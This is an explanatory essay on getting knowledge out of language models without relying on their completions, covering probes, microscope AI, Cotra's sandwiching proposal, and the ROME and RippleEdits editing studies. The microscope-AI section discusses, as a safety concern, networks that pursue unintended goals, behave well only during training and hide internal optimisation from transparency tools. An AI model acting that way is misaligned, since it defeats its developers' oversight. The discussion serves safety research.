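# Getting knowledge out of a language model without asking it for completions

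## What next-token training teaches, and the ways to get at it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a small piece of text) that might come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, which gives it a broad base of information. The result is a base model. In post-training, they refine the base model for some use, most often as an assistant that answers questions.

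People usually get information out of either kind of model by asking for a completion. Software draws a next token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A completion therefore continues a document, and if the document would plausibly continue with a mistake, a good completion contains that mistake, regardless of what else the network has learned about the subject. People disagree about how much more the network has learned than its completions show, and researchers have tried several ways of finding out that do not rely on completions alone.

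### Tokens, weights and activations

A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. DeepSeek's models, for example, receive the name DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), transforms the vectors through a series of layers, and converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

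A language model's weights are numbers that give the strengths of the connections in its network. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input. A sentence about Marie Curie and a question about tax law produce different activations from the same weights.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector at each token position and update it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the vector for the token itself. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform what is already at a position. Each layer computes its output from the current vector and adds that output to the stream, so at any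 depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far.

This additive structure makes the stream a natural place to measure what the network has computed. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and because layers take their input by linear projection, a simple linear tool may be able to pick up the same information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do clear out what earlier layers wrote, so information may be present halfway through the network but gone by the output.

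### What the loss rewards

Pre-training adjusts the weights to lower a single number, the next-token loss. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

or, in words, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 for the true token costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 nats and 0.01 costs 4.6.

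Learning facts lowers this number. Suppose a text reads "The Battle of Hastings took place in the year", and the year is a single token. A model that has learned only that a year must follow, and spreads its probability evenly over a thousand of them, has a loss of 6.9 nats on that token. A model that has learned the date has a loss near zero. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, extends the point to reasoning. In its example, a transcript somewhere on the internet records a physics student asking a professor a question, and a model has to capture some of the physics behind the reply to predict it well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that good enough prediction means understanding the reality behind the text. He also disputed that a model which learns from human writing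 can never surpass human performance.

That argument shows what the loss can reward, but not what a given network has learned. Learning any regularity that helps prediction lowers the loss, even if the regularity is shallow. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can learn only how often one token follows another. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but few people would say that a table of frequencies holds knowledge about a president.

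The loss also comes apart from the truth in a way that matters more here. Take a question to which 70% of the texts that raise it give a popular myth as the answer, while 30% give the truth. A model that predicts the myth with probability 0.7 and the truth with 0.3 pays, on average,

0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 ≈ 0.61 nats.

A model that puts 0.95 on the truth and 0.05 on the myth pays

0.7 × 3.00 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 2.11 nats.

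No prediction can do better than 0.61 on these texts, so training pushes the network to repeat the myth as often as people do, even if it can tell the myth from the truth. Being able to tell them apart may well help it. A network that separates medical textbooks from chain emails can lower its loss further by predicting the truth after the textbooks and the myth after the emails, which requires both answers.

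Kalai and colleagues give a general version of the argument. When a model's loss is at a minimum, scaling all its probabilities above some threshold up or down cannot lower the loss. The total probability that the model gives to the strings above that threshold must therefore match their share of the training text. Base models do tend to be well calibrated in practice, but they are calibrated to the text, including its errors.

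*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the models of the time for the effect, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The paper calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models generally did worse on these questions but better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, as one would expect if they had simply learned the text more closely.

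With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the best model in that study answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a human participant. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative. Changing the prompt changed the share of truthful answers but did not significantly change the share that were both true and informative, because much of the improvement came from answers like "no comment". So the study shows imitation, but leaves open whether GPT-3 also held the right answers.

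### Why a completion can understate what the network has learned

A language model imitates the tone of its sources as well as their content, which is one reason its completions can misrepresent what it knows. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports on a classical Chinese model trained only on next-token prediction. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 2.39 times as high for fabricated historical events as for real ones in a sample of 92, a difference of about 0.87 nats per token. The model's writing did not reflect this difference as doubt. It used more markers of uncertainty on questions it knew than on questions it did not, because such phrases are a stylistic convention in classical prose. The perplexity result needs careful interpretation, since partly fabricated events scored higher than wholly fabricated ones, which would be odd if perplexity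 simply measured truth.

Sampling is a separate problem, because a completion is one draw from a distribution and doesn't show the rest of it. Suppose a model, asked which city the Empire State Building is in, assigns probabilities of 0.40 to "Chicago", 0.35 to "NYC" and 0.25 to "New York City" (the numbers are invented). The right city has 60% of the probability, but software that always picks the most likely option will output "Chicago". *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) cites this kind of mismatch and the effect of a question's wording as reasons not to judge a model by a single answer. Rare answers are even harder to see, since one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a thousand samples. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can avoid much of this problem by scoring candidate answers directly, provided they can think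 of the candidates.

A network can store a fact in a form that only some inputs trigger, and looking at its probabilities doesn't help if the question doesn't trigger the fact. A model that has learned from sentences running from a name to a description may fail when the question runs from the description to the name, which researchers call the reversal curse. Letter counting may be another case. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. They consider R1 the better model for the task. It is also possible that V3 had stored the spelling but the question alone did not trigger it.

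A model can also give a wrong completion because it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts got three different wrong dates. They show that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated base model should err on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Claims that a method can extract the right date in such cases would deserve suspicion.

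### What assistant training changes

Post-training changes what the model is trained to produce. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. Answers no longer have to match what people commonly write, so training favours popular myths less. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The 70% myth is therefore mainly a problem in base models, although raters can reward the truth only where they recognise it.

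The same training also distorts a model's answers. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to such tests will tend to get confident guesses. Calibration can also suffer. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

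After assistant training, a model still samples its answer token by token, and it can still fail to recall a fact when the question doesn't match the form in which its weights store it. Intermediate reasoning can help with recall, as it did for R1 with the letters. But Gekhman and colleagues found a gap between internal and expressed knowledge in three models that had all been through assistant training, so that training had not closed the gap. The models were small and open, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

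### Three senses of "knows"

Much of the argument over these gaps depends on what it means for a model to know something. In a behavioural sense, a model knows X if it produces X under some prompt. Lin and colleagues remarked in 2021 that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer in this sense, because research had revealed so little about how such networks work internally. The definition also needs to limit which prompts count, since almost any model will produce an answer that the prompt already contains.

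In a weaker sense, a model knows X if someone can decode X from its activations. This is easy to test, but it's also easy to read too much into a positive result. A researcher may be able to recover the number of letters in a city's name from the activations for that name, even if the network never uses that number afterwards. And a flexible enough decoder, given enough labelled examples, may learn to compute X from other information in the activations.

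The causal sense requires the network to use X in its computation. Researchers test this by changing the relevant activation or weight and checking whether the output changes as predicted. For example, if they replace the network's representation of France with that of Italy, its answer to a question about the capital should change from Paris to Rome. A network may use X without being able to state it, as when it applies a grammatical rule correctly but describes the rule wrongly when asked.

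### The routes in

Researchers often use four methods to get at what a model has learned. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a network's activations. An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and describes it in words. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a modest set of examples, in the hope that its answers will draw on more of what it has already learned, but this also changes the weights being studied. Weight reading analyses the weights without running any text through the model.

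Probes and verbalisers share a limit because both read activations, and each activation comes from one input. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated from controlled experiments that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights can store 16 billion bits. The residual stream at one token position has only hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Activations recorded during a question about Marie Curie can reveal only the stored knowledge that the question calls up, and not, for example, what the weights hold on tax law. Researchers therefore have to choose their inputs well, which is a problem if they hope to find something nobody has thought to ask about. The weights contain all the stored knowledge at once, but it is unlabelled, and a single weight need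 not correspond to a single fact.

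## Three answers to the question

Researchers give three main answers to whether anyone can find out what a language model has learned without relying on its completions. The reading view holds that instruments applied to the network can recover knowledge that its completions leave out. The eliciting view holds that the model is the best tool for reading its own weights, so the way to get at its knowledge is to make it answer better. The sceptical view holds that there is little separable knowledge to recover, and that read-outs largely show what the researcher supplied. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and one of the sharpest sceptical arguments came from someone who thought the truth lay somewhere between that argument and its opposite.

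### The network as a microscope

The most ambitious version of the reading view is Chris Olah's idea of microscope AI. In 2019, Olah led OpenAI's Clarity team, which worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Evan Hubinger described the idea that year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post based on long exchanges with Olah. Hubinger warned that the post gave his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

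The plan is to train a network to predict some body of data, look inside it to see what it has learned, and let people act on what they find. Olah contrasted this with Google Translate, which people use by typing in a sentence and getting back a translation. The corresponding microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the program. A linguist might use it to study how the network separates two senses of a word, without having it translate anything.

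For this to work, people must be able to learn about something other than the network by looking inside it. Olah argued in an earlier essay that they can, comparing a trained network to a telescope, which matters mainly for what it shows of the sky. The comparison needs some care with language models because they are trained on text. The direct result of looking inside one is a regularity in what people write, which may reflect a popular myth.

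Olah also had a safety motive. Many people working on AI safety assumed that developers would build agents, systems that act in the world themselves, because agents would outcompete systems that only supply information. Olah mostly agreed that agents would be more competitive but didn't think this forced anyone to build them. A network that only predicts, and whose knowledge affects the world through human decisions, has fewer ways to do damage. Inspecting such a network also has an advantage over asking it questions, because training shapes answers directly and may produce answers that imitate or please. The hope is that whatever the network uses internally to make its predictions has to be accurate enough to predict with.

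*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) reduced microscope AI to two steps. Developers train a predictive model on the data they want to understand, and use transparency tools to verify that it isn't performing any optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores best by some goal. They then use such tools to understand what the model has learned, and use that understanding to guide human decisions. A network that optimises internally could have a goal its developers never intended, and could behave well in training only as a means to that goal. Many safety proposals try to ensure that any such goal is a good one. In microscope AI, developers try to avoid such goals altogether, and halt if their tools detect optimisation.

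Predicting may not be separable from optimising, though. A good model of the world should be able to predict a strong chess player's next move, and that seems to involve finding a good move. Hubinger argued more generally that a model that can answer which action is best for some agent in some state is probably running a search. Developers would have to rule out such queries or find a safe way to handle them. Their tools would also have to detect optimisation before the network could hide it. Hubinger also mentioned Paul Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisers. That argument relies on a limit no computer can reach, so it may not apply to real networks.

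This plan depends on the quality of the tools, and Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret for a while as they improved. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to interpret because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Somewhat larger models are harder to interpret. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead, while more powerful networks have room for the proper concepts. As evidence, he said that he found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He guessed that the trend would continue until networks reached about human level, and that they would then use concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

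Two image networks are weak evidence for a curve that extends to human level and beyond. The alien concepts would also appear in the networks where a microscope is most useful, since people have less to learn from a network that uses only familiar concepts. Hubinger thought the decline might only reflect the limits of an unaided human reader, and that a reader with enough AI assistance could keep up.

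Olah himself generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive. He saw four ways in which interpretability could help with safety and ranked microscopes last, behind auditing networks for faults, designing them deliberately, and giving them feedback on how they reach their outputs. Hubinger thought training good predictors looked affordable, given the success of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but the cost of extracting their knowledge was unknown. He also saw limits to how useful that knowledge would be, since human understanding can't replace fine motor control, and hiring people to make large numbers of small decisions is too expensive. It might be enough for a few large decisions, such as those a chief executive makes.

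The term has since come to cover something more modest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes microscope AI as a method of scientific discovery in which a scientist trains a network on a data set, then uses interpretability tools to find out which patterns the network relies on, some of which may be new. Networks can model nonlinear relationships and handle massive data of mixed kinds, which other methods of analysis typically can't. But the work takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself, and few scientists have all three.

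### Making the model answer better

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for eliciting in 2021, using medicine as her example. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of writing about symptoms and remedies, and its answers to certain prompts suggested that it could draw on this material. Cotra's intuition was that it could give a sick person better advice than people on Reddit would. But by default it continued the text as a random internet user might. She wanted researchers to find out how to get the best health advice GPT-3 could give, even where the people training it understood less about illness than it did.

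This is difficult because nobody can write down a formula for good advice. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, surpassed the best human players by training only on whether it won or lost. Trainers have to rely on human judgement for medical advice, and the judges may be worse at medicine than the model. Cotra proposed practising on cases where someone can check the result. Non-experts train the model, then experts who took no part in the training judge how well it performs. She called this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

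Keeping the experts out is fairer, and it also helps show where any improvement comes from. If doctors had written the training answers, better advice afterwards might only show that the model had learned from the doctors. If laypeople did the training, most of the improvement has to come from somewhere else, most likely from what the model learned in pre-training.

Another, more general reason to think that a network is the best decoder of its own weights is that training adjusted all its parts together. The effect of a weight depends on the activations that reach it and on what later layers do with the result. So the network already contains working machinery for whatever format its knowledge is in, while an outside tool has to discover that format and may be designed to find a simple one that doesn't exist. When GPT-3 correctly completes a sentence about the symptoms of measles, this machinery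 retrieves the fact and turns it into English, even though nobody knows how. On the eliciting view, trainers only have to get the network to use this machinery on the right questions, which should take far fewer examples than teaching it medicine from scratch.

Cotra also doubted that tools resembling neuroscience would scale to cases where people lack the concepts that the model uses. Olah expected models beyond human level to use such alien concepts. A person who couldn't understand one of these concepts in the activations might still be able to use advice that the model derives from it.

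*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a stronger claim about self-knowledge, which it calls the privileged access hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model may have access to internal information that outsiders would struggle to recover by analysing the network or having a different model explain it. Researchers who start from this hypothesis ask a model to explain its own decisions, which takes no special tools and no access to the weights.

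Cotra's proposal requires a model only to use what it has stored, which is easier than describing it. In practice, asking a model and reading it can overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers often build an outside explainer by fine-tuning a copy of the model it is meant to explain.

People who favour reading a model's internals object that Cotra's method treats the network as a black box. Some who commented on a draft of her proposal wanted researchers to find where the network stores its medical knowledge and make it use that knowledge, instead of training it until its advice improved. Part of their concern is that researchers wouldn't know when to stop training. Judges who know less than the model may reward advice that merely looks good, and researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the model could have done better. Cotra agreed that this was a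 major problem and thought that attempts at sandwiching might help with it. Assistants are now normally trained on human judgements, but this didn't close the gap between internal and expressed knowledge in the models that Gekhman and colleagues tested.

### Truth mixed with error

Cotra assumed that GPT-3 had medical knowledge. A commenter on her proposal questioned this by describing two extremes. In one, the network has a model of the medical facts and filters it through the biases of whichever writer it is imitating. Its bad advice is then only imitation, and training can bring out better advice. In the other, the network has learned many statements that people might make about medicine but has nothing to distinguish good advice from nonsense. Trying to draw out its knowledge would then not help, and the trainers would have to supply a way to tell which statements are true. The commenter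 thought that GPT-3 was at some unknown point between the two.

Training might favour a separate model of the facts because it takes fewer numbers to store. Suppose that 50 kinds of writer discuss 1,000 remedies. A network without a separate model has to learn how likely each kind of writer is to recommend each remedy, which takes 50,000 numbers. A network that stores whether each remedy works and how reliable each kind of writer is needs only 1,050. If textbooks are right 90% of the time and forum posts 60%, this second network predicts that a textbook will recommend a remedy with probability 0.9 if the remedy works and 0.1 if it doesn't. For a forum post, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Since a network has a limited number of weights, storing fewer numbers leaves more weights for learning everything else.

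The space saved by storing the truth depends on writers making their mistakes independently, but people copy errors from each other. A network may therefore predict the texts best by storing what most doctors say about a remedy rather than whether it works. Only a remedy that most doctors are wrong about would reveal the difference. The count supports the idea that networks store something more compact than a list of opinions, but it doesn't show that what they store is the truth.

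Another sceptical question is why a network trained to imitate people should contain knowledge that people don't have. A second commenter gave the example of drug side effects. Suppose that 15 facts about a patient determine how severe the effects will be, through a formula with 5,000 parameters. Researchers may never find the formula, but patients describe their reactions online, and a network could predict their posts better by learning it. The first commenter accepted that someone might extract useful medical statistics this way, but doubted that Cotra would count this as success. Running a network on thousands of invented patients and tabulating the results is more like conducting a survey than getting frank advice.

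In the same exchange, the first commenter defined implicit knowledge as any expertise that a suitable method can bring out. This makes the claim testable, but the answer then depends on the method. Someone can always blame a failure on the method, and a method that succeeds may have added the expertise itself. For example, a probe trained on a thousand medical claims that doctors have marked true or false draws on the doctors' judgements. It could therefore serve as the outside filter that a thoroughly mixed network would need, so its success wouldn't show whether the network was thoroughly mixed.

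### Complexity and size

Some sceptics make a broader argument that applies to any attempt to understand a large network in detail. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every day in between. Ecologists can't do the same for an ecosystem, because its parts affect one another so much that the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. This property is called computational irreducibility. If large networks are more like ecosystems than planets, predicting one takes at least as much computation as running it. These sceptics cite the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to model the brain from the bottom up, which they regard as a failure. They accept that coarse models can make reliable predictions about complex systems, but only narrow ones.

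Critics of the argument reply that irreducibility is a matter of degree. Every science except fundamental physics relies on coarse models, which predict poorly in ecology and rather well in chemistry, and it is hard to know in advance which the study of networks will resemble. Networks are very complicated, but unlike with brains, researchers know every step of the computation and can repeat an experiment exactly.

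The argument is also about predicting behaviour, which isn't quite what someone wants to know when they ask whether GPT-3 has learned the symptoms of measles. Probes and verbalisers involve running the network anyway, so irreducibility is mainly a problem for people who hope to read weights without running anything. It gives the eliciting view some support, because eliciting is a way of running the network.

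*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* answers general arguments of this kind with one plausible account of how interpretability could help, based on what researchers have learned from current models. The paper doesn't present this as the strongest case available. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) observed that people in the field are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal, even though the number of success stories is rising fast.

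The objection from size is that any account of a network a person can understand is much smaller than the network, so it leaves something out, and that may be what made the network useful. People use large networks because smaller ones don't work as well. Having a larger AI interpret the network doesn't seem to solve the problem, since somebody would then have to understand the larger AI.

Olah answered that an account of a network can be gigantic and still be understandable. He imagined a kind of reverse compilation that turns a network into code people can read, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. An engineer can find and understand the part of Linux that handles a keyboard without keeping the rest in mind. If a network's knowledge divides up in the same way, its size only adds labour, but otherwise the objection stands. People can test what the larger AI reports about a network without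 understanding that AI, by changing the weight or activation in question and seeing what happens.

Another answer is to give up whatever people can't understand. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad, proposes a Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, developers can train a purely predictive model of the world that is accurate enough for its purpose (in his case, ending the period of greatest danger from AI). A group of people would also fully understand the model, the way they understand existing science. The idea suits knowledge of how things work better than skill. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but nobody can fully explain how the best programs play so well.

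davidad called the hypothesis speculative, but found it much more plausible than eliciting latent knowledge, that is, getting a system to report truths it has learned but doesn't state. He later described the draft as largely outdated. It also offers little help with ordinary language models, because it concerns models that developers would train to be understood, and nobody trained GPT-3 that way.

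### The points in dispute

The three views lead people to expect different answers to the following questions.

- Does a network store knowledge separably, so that someone can find or change one fact and leave the rest alone?
- Does a read-out show what the network has learned, or what the reader supplied through labels, training and the choice of questions?
- Is there more inside a model than comes out, even after people have drawn many answers from it and looked at its probabilities?
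- Can anyone pick out the truth in a network without labels, where no person is able to check the answers?
- Does fine-tuning uncover knowledge that a model already had, or teach it something new?
- Can people read facts from the weights without running the network at all?
- Has anyone learned something about the world from a network's insides that nobody knew before?

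## How knowledge is stored in the weights

Researchers looking for facts in a network's weights have mostly studied facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle". They can identify fairly well which computations matter when a model recalls such a fact, but it is much less clear that the fact has its own place in the weights. If every fact did, someone could find it there, read it, and remove it without disturbing anything else.

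### MLP layers as memories

MLP layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers, hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory made of keys and values. An MLP layer has two weight matrices. It multiplies the incoming vector x by the first matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies what is left by the second. Leaving out some constants, this comes to

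output = Σ max(0, x · kᵢ) × vᵢ

where kᵢ is row i of the first matrix (the key) and vᵢ is column i of the second (the value). The product x · kᵢ is large when x points in much the same direction as the row, so the row works as a pattern detector. The layer then adds the matching column to the residual stream, in proportion to the strength of the match. If three rows give 0.2, 1.5 and −0.7, the layer adds 0.2 times the first column and 1.5 times the second, and ignores the third.

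To see what the rows detect, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 rows in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each row, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that matched it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every row and 3.6 on average. Rows in lower layers mostly detected surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while rows in upper layers more often detected topics, such as television shows.

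The columns were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the text that best matched the corresponding row. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers, and the rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper ones, though that is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

A topic such as television shows is also much broader than a fact about one programme. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 rows in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual column. The layer's output is therefore usually a blend of hundreds of entries. When a column's top word did match the layer's, it was often a common word like "the" or "of".

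### From the Space Needle to Seattle

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two models recall facts: GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. For each model, they chose about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, then blocked parts of the computation to see how that affected recall. Their account applies to prompts like "The Space Needle is in the city of".

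Recall starts at the last token of the subject's name, where the whole name is first available. The early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at that position. By the upper layers, nearly half of the vector's 50 top-ranked words came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, they included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

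The words after the name can't affect this vector, because a transformer of this kind only passes information forwards. So the network retrieves many associations with the Space Needle before it processes the words that show which one is needed. Some associations are wrong. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok.

Meanwhile, attention carries information from the words "is in the city of" to the last position in the prompt. Blocking this step lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. In later layers, attention carries the answer from the subject's name to the last position, and blocking this lowered the probability by up to 60%. Attention also selects the answer at this later step. In GPT-2, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, but first in what the attention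 layer added to the last position.

An attention layer produced the answer in this way for 68% of the GPT-2 prompts. In 30% of these cases, and 39% of the equivalent cases in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues also found the link between subject and answer in the weights of one attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. So attention layers seem to store some facts as well as move information around.

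How much MLP and attention layers each contribute to storing and recalling facts also depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, but attention matters more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP layer from small models and found that, with enough training, the models stored about as much knowledge per weight as they had with those layers.

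### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to look for the activations that determine the model's answer. The method runs the same prompt three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually makes the correct answer much less likely. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise on "The Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run keeps the noise but restores one of the recorded activations, or those of a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, the restored activations carried information needed for the answer.

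Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

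They tested the idea by writing new facts into the weights, using a method they named Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second matrix W of one MLP layer as a table that returns a value v for each key k, so that Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value. The key k\* is the pattern of row activations that the name produces, averaged over texts with random beginnings. A numerical search finds the value v\*, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing what sort of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. The new matrix is

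W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column vector times one row vector. It changes the outputs for other keys only to the extent that they overlap with k\*. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, the output for a key at right angles to k\* stays the same. If a key's dot product with k\* is 0.6, its output changes by 60% as much as the output for k\*.

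Meng and colleagues tried this on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. When they asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was still right, the model preferred that answer in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement instead reduced this to 40.4%. A ROME edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine led the model to write that he had invented the first vaccine, but didn't lead it to place the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine too.

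This is good evidence that a small change to one matrix can behave like a change to one fact. But the scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, and the edits work in one direction, which fits the reversal curse. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

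If causal tracing finds where a network stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing located many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit in this model. Some appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, but the edits still worked.

They then edited each fact at nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

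That result needs some care, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they got the same result when they scored edits on rephrased prompts or on similar subjects. They also tried other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, where knowing the fact's location should help. Across all their tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

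Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Since the residual stream is a sum, a large enough contribution from one layer can override what several others have added. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold a fact, but the original may have been stored elsewhere and may still be there, overridden by the new one. Tracing shows which activations carry the information during recall, but not which weights produced them or whether other weights could.

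This weakens the claim that the fact is "there", meaning stored in full in one place. Supporting that claim would take a different experiment, in which removing some weights made the model lose the fact under every phrasing but keep the rest of its knowledge. Edited facts are poor evidence of how a model stores what it learns in training. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer was edited, but an edited fact has a location because an editor chose one, and ordinary training may not store a fact in one place.

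### Whether the consequences follow

A person who learns they were wrong about who Prince's sibling is will also change their answer about the sibling's job. If a network stored the fact once and worked out its consequences when needed, editing the fact would change the consequences too. Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test this. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses Prince to illustrate several of the benchmark's categories, and *SUIT* (2025) gives scores for three editing methods (MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SUIT itself) on 100 single edits about popular subjects.

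| What the question tests | Example after changing Prince's sibling | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject under another name | Sibling of Prince, by his full name | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A further fact about the new answer | Profession of Prince's sibling | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| The subject by description | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
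| A logical consequence | Who the new sibling's siblings are | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother, who should stay the same | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

The two newer methods handle other names for the subject perfectly but do badly on logical consequences, which *ChainEdit* (2025) calls the most challenging category. The zeros may occur because methods like ROME attach the new value to a key that the subject's name produces, and "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain the name. The network may identify the founder as Prince, but too late or at the wrong position to trigger the edited entry. Still, an exact zero for all three methods is odd enough that the test is worth repeating on more edits.

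Some successes are also less impressive than they look. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9% of the RippleEdits questions it used for testing, the answer appears word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get them right by copying.

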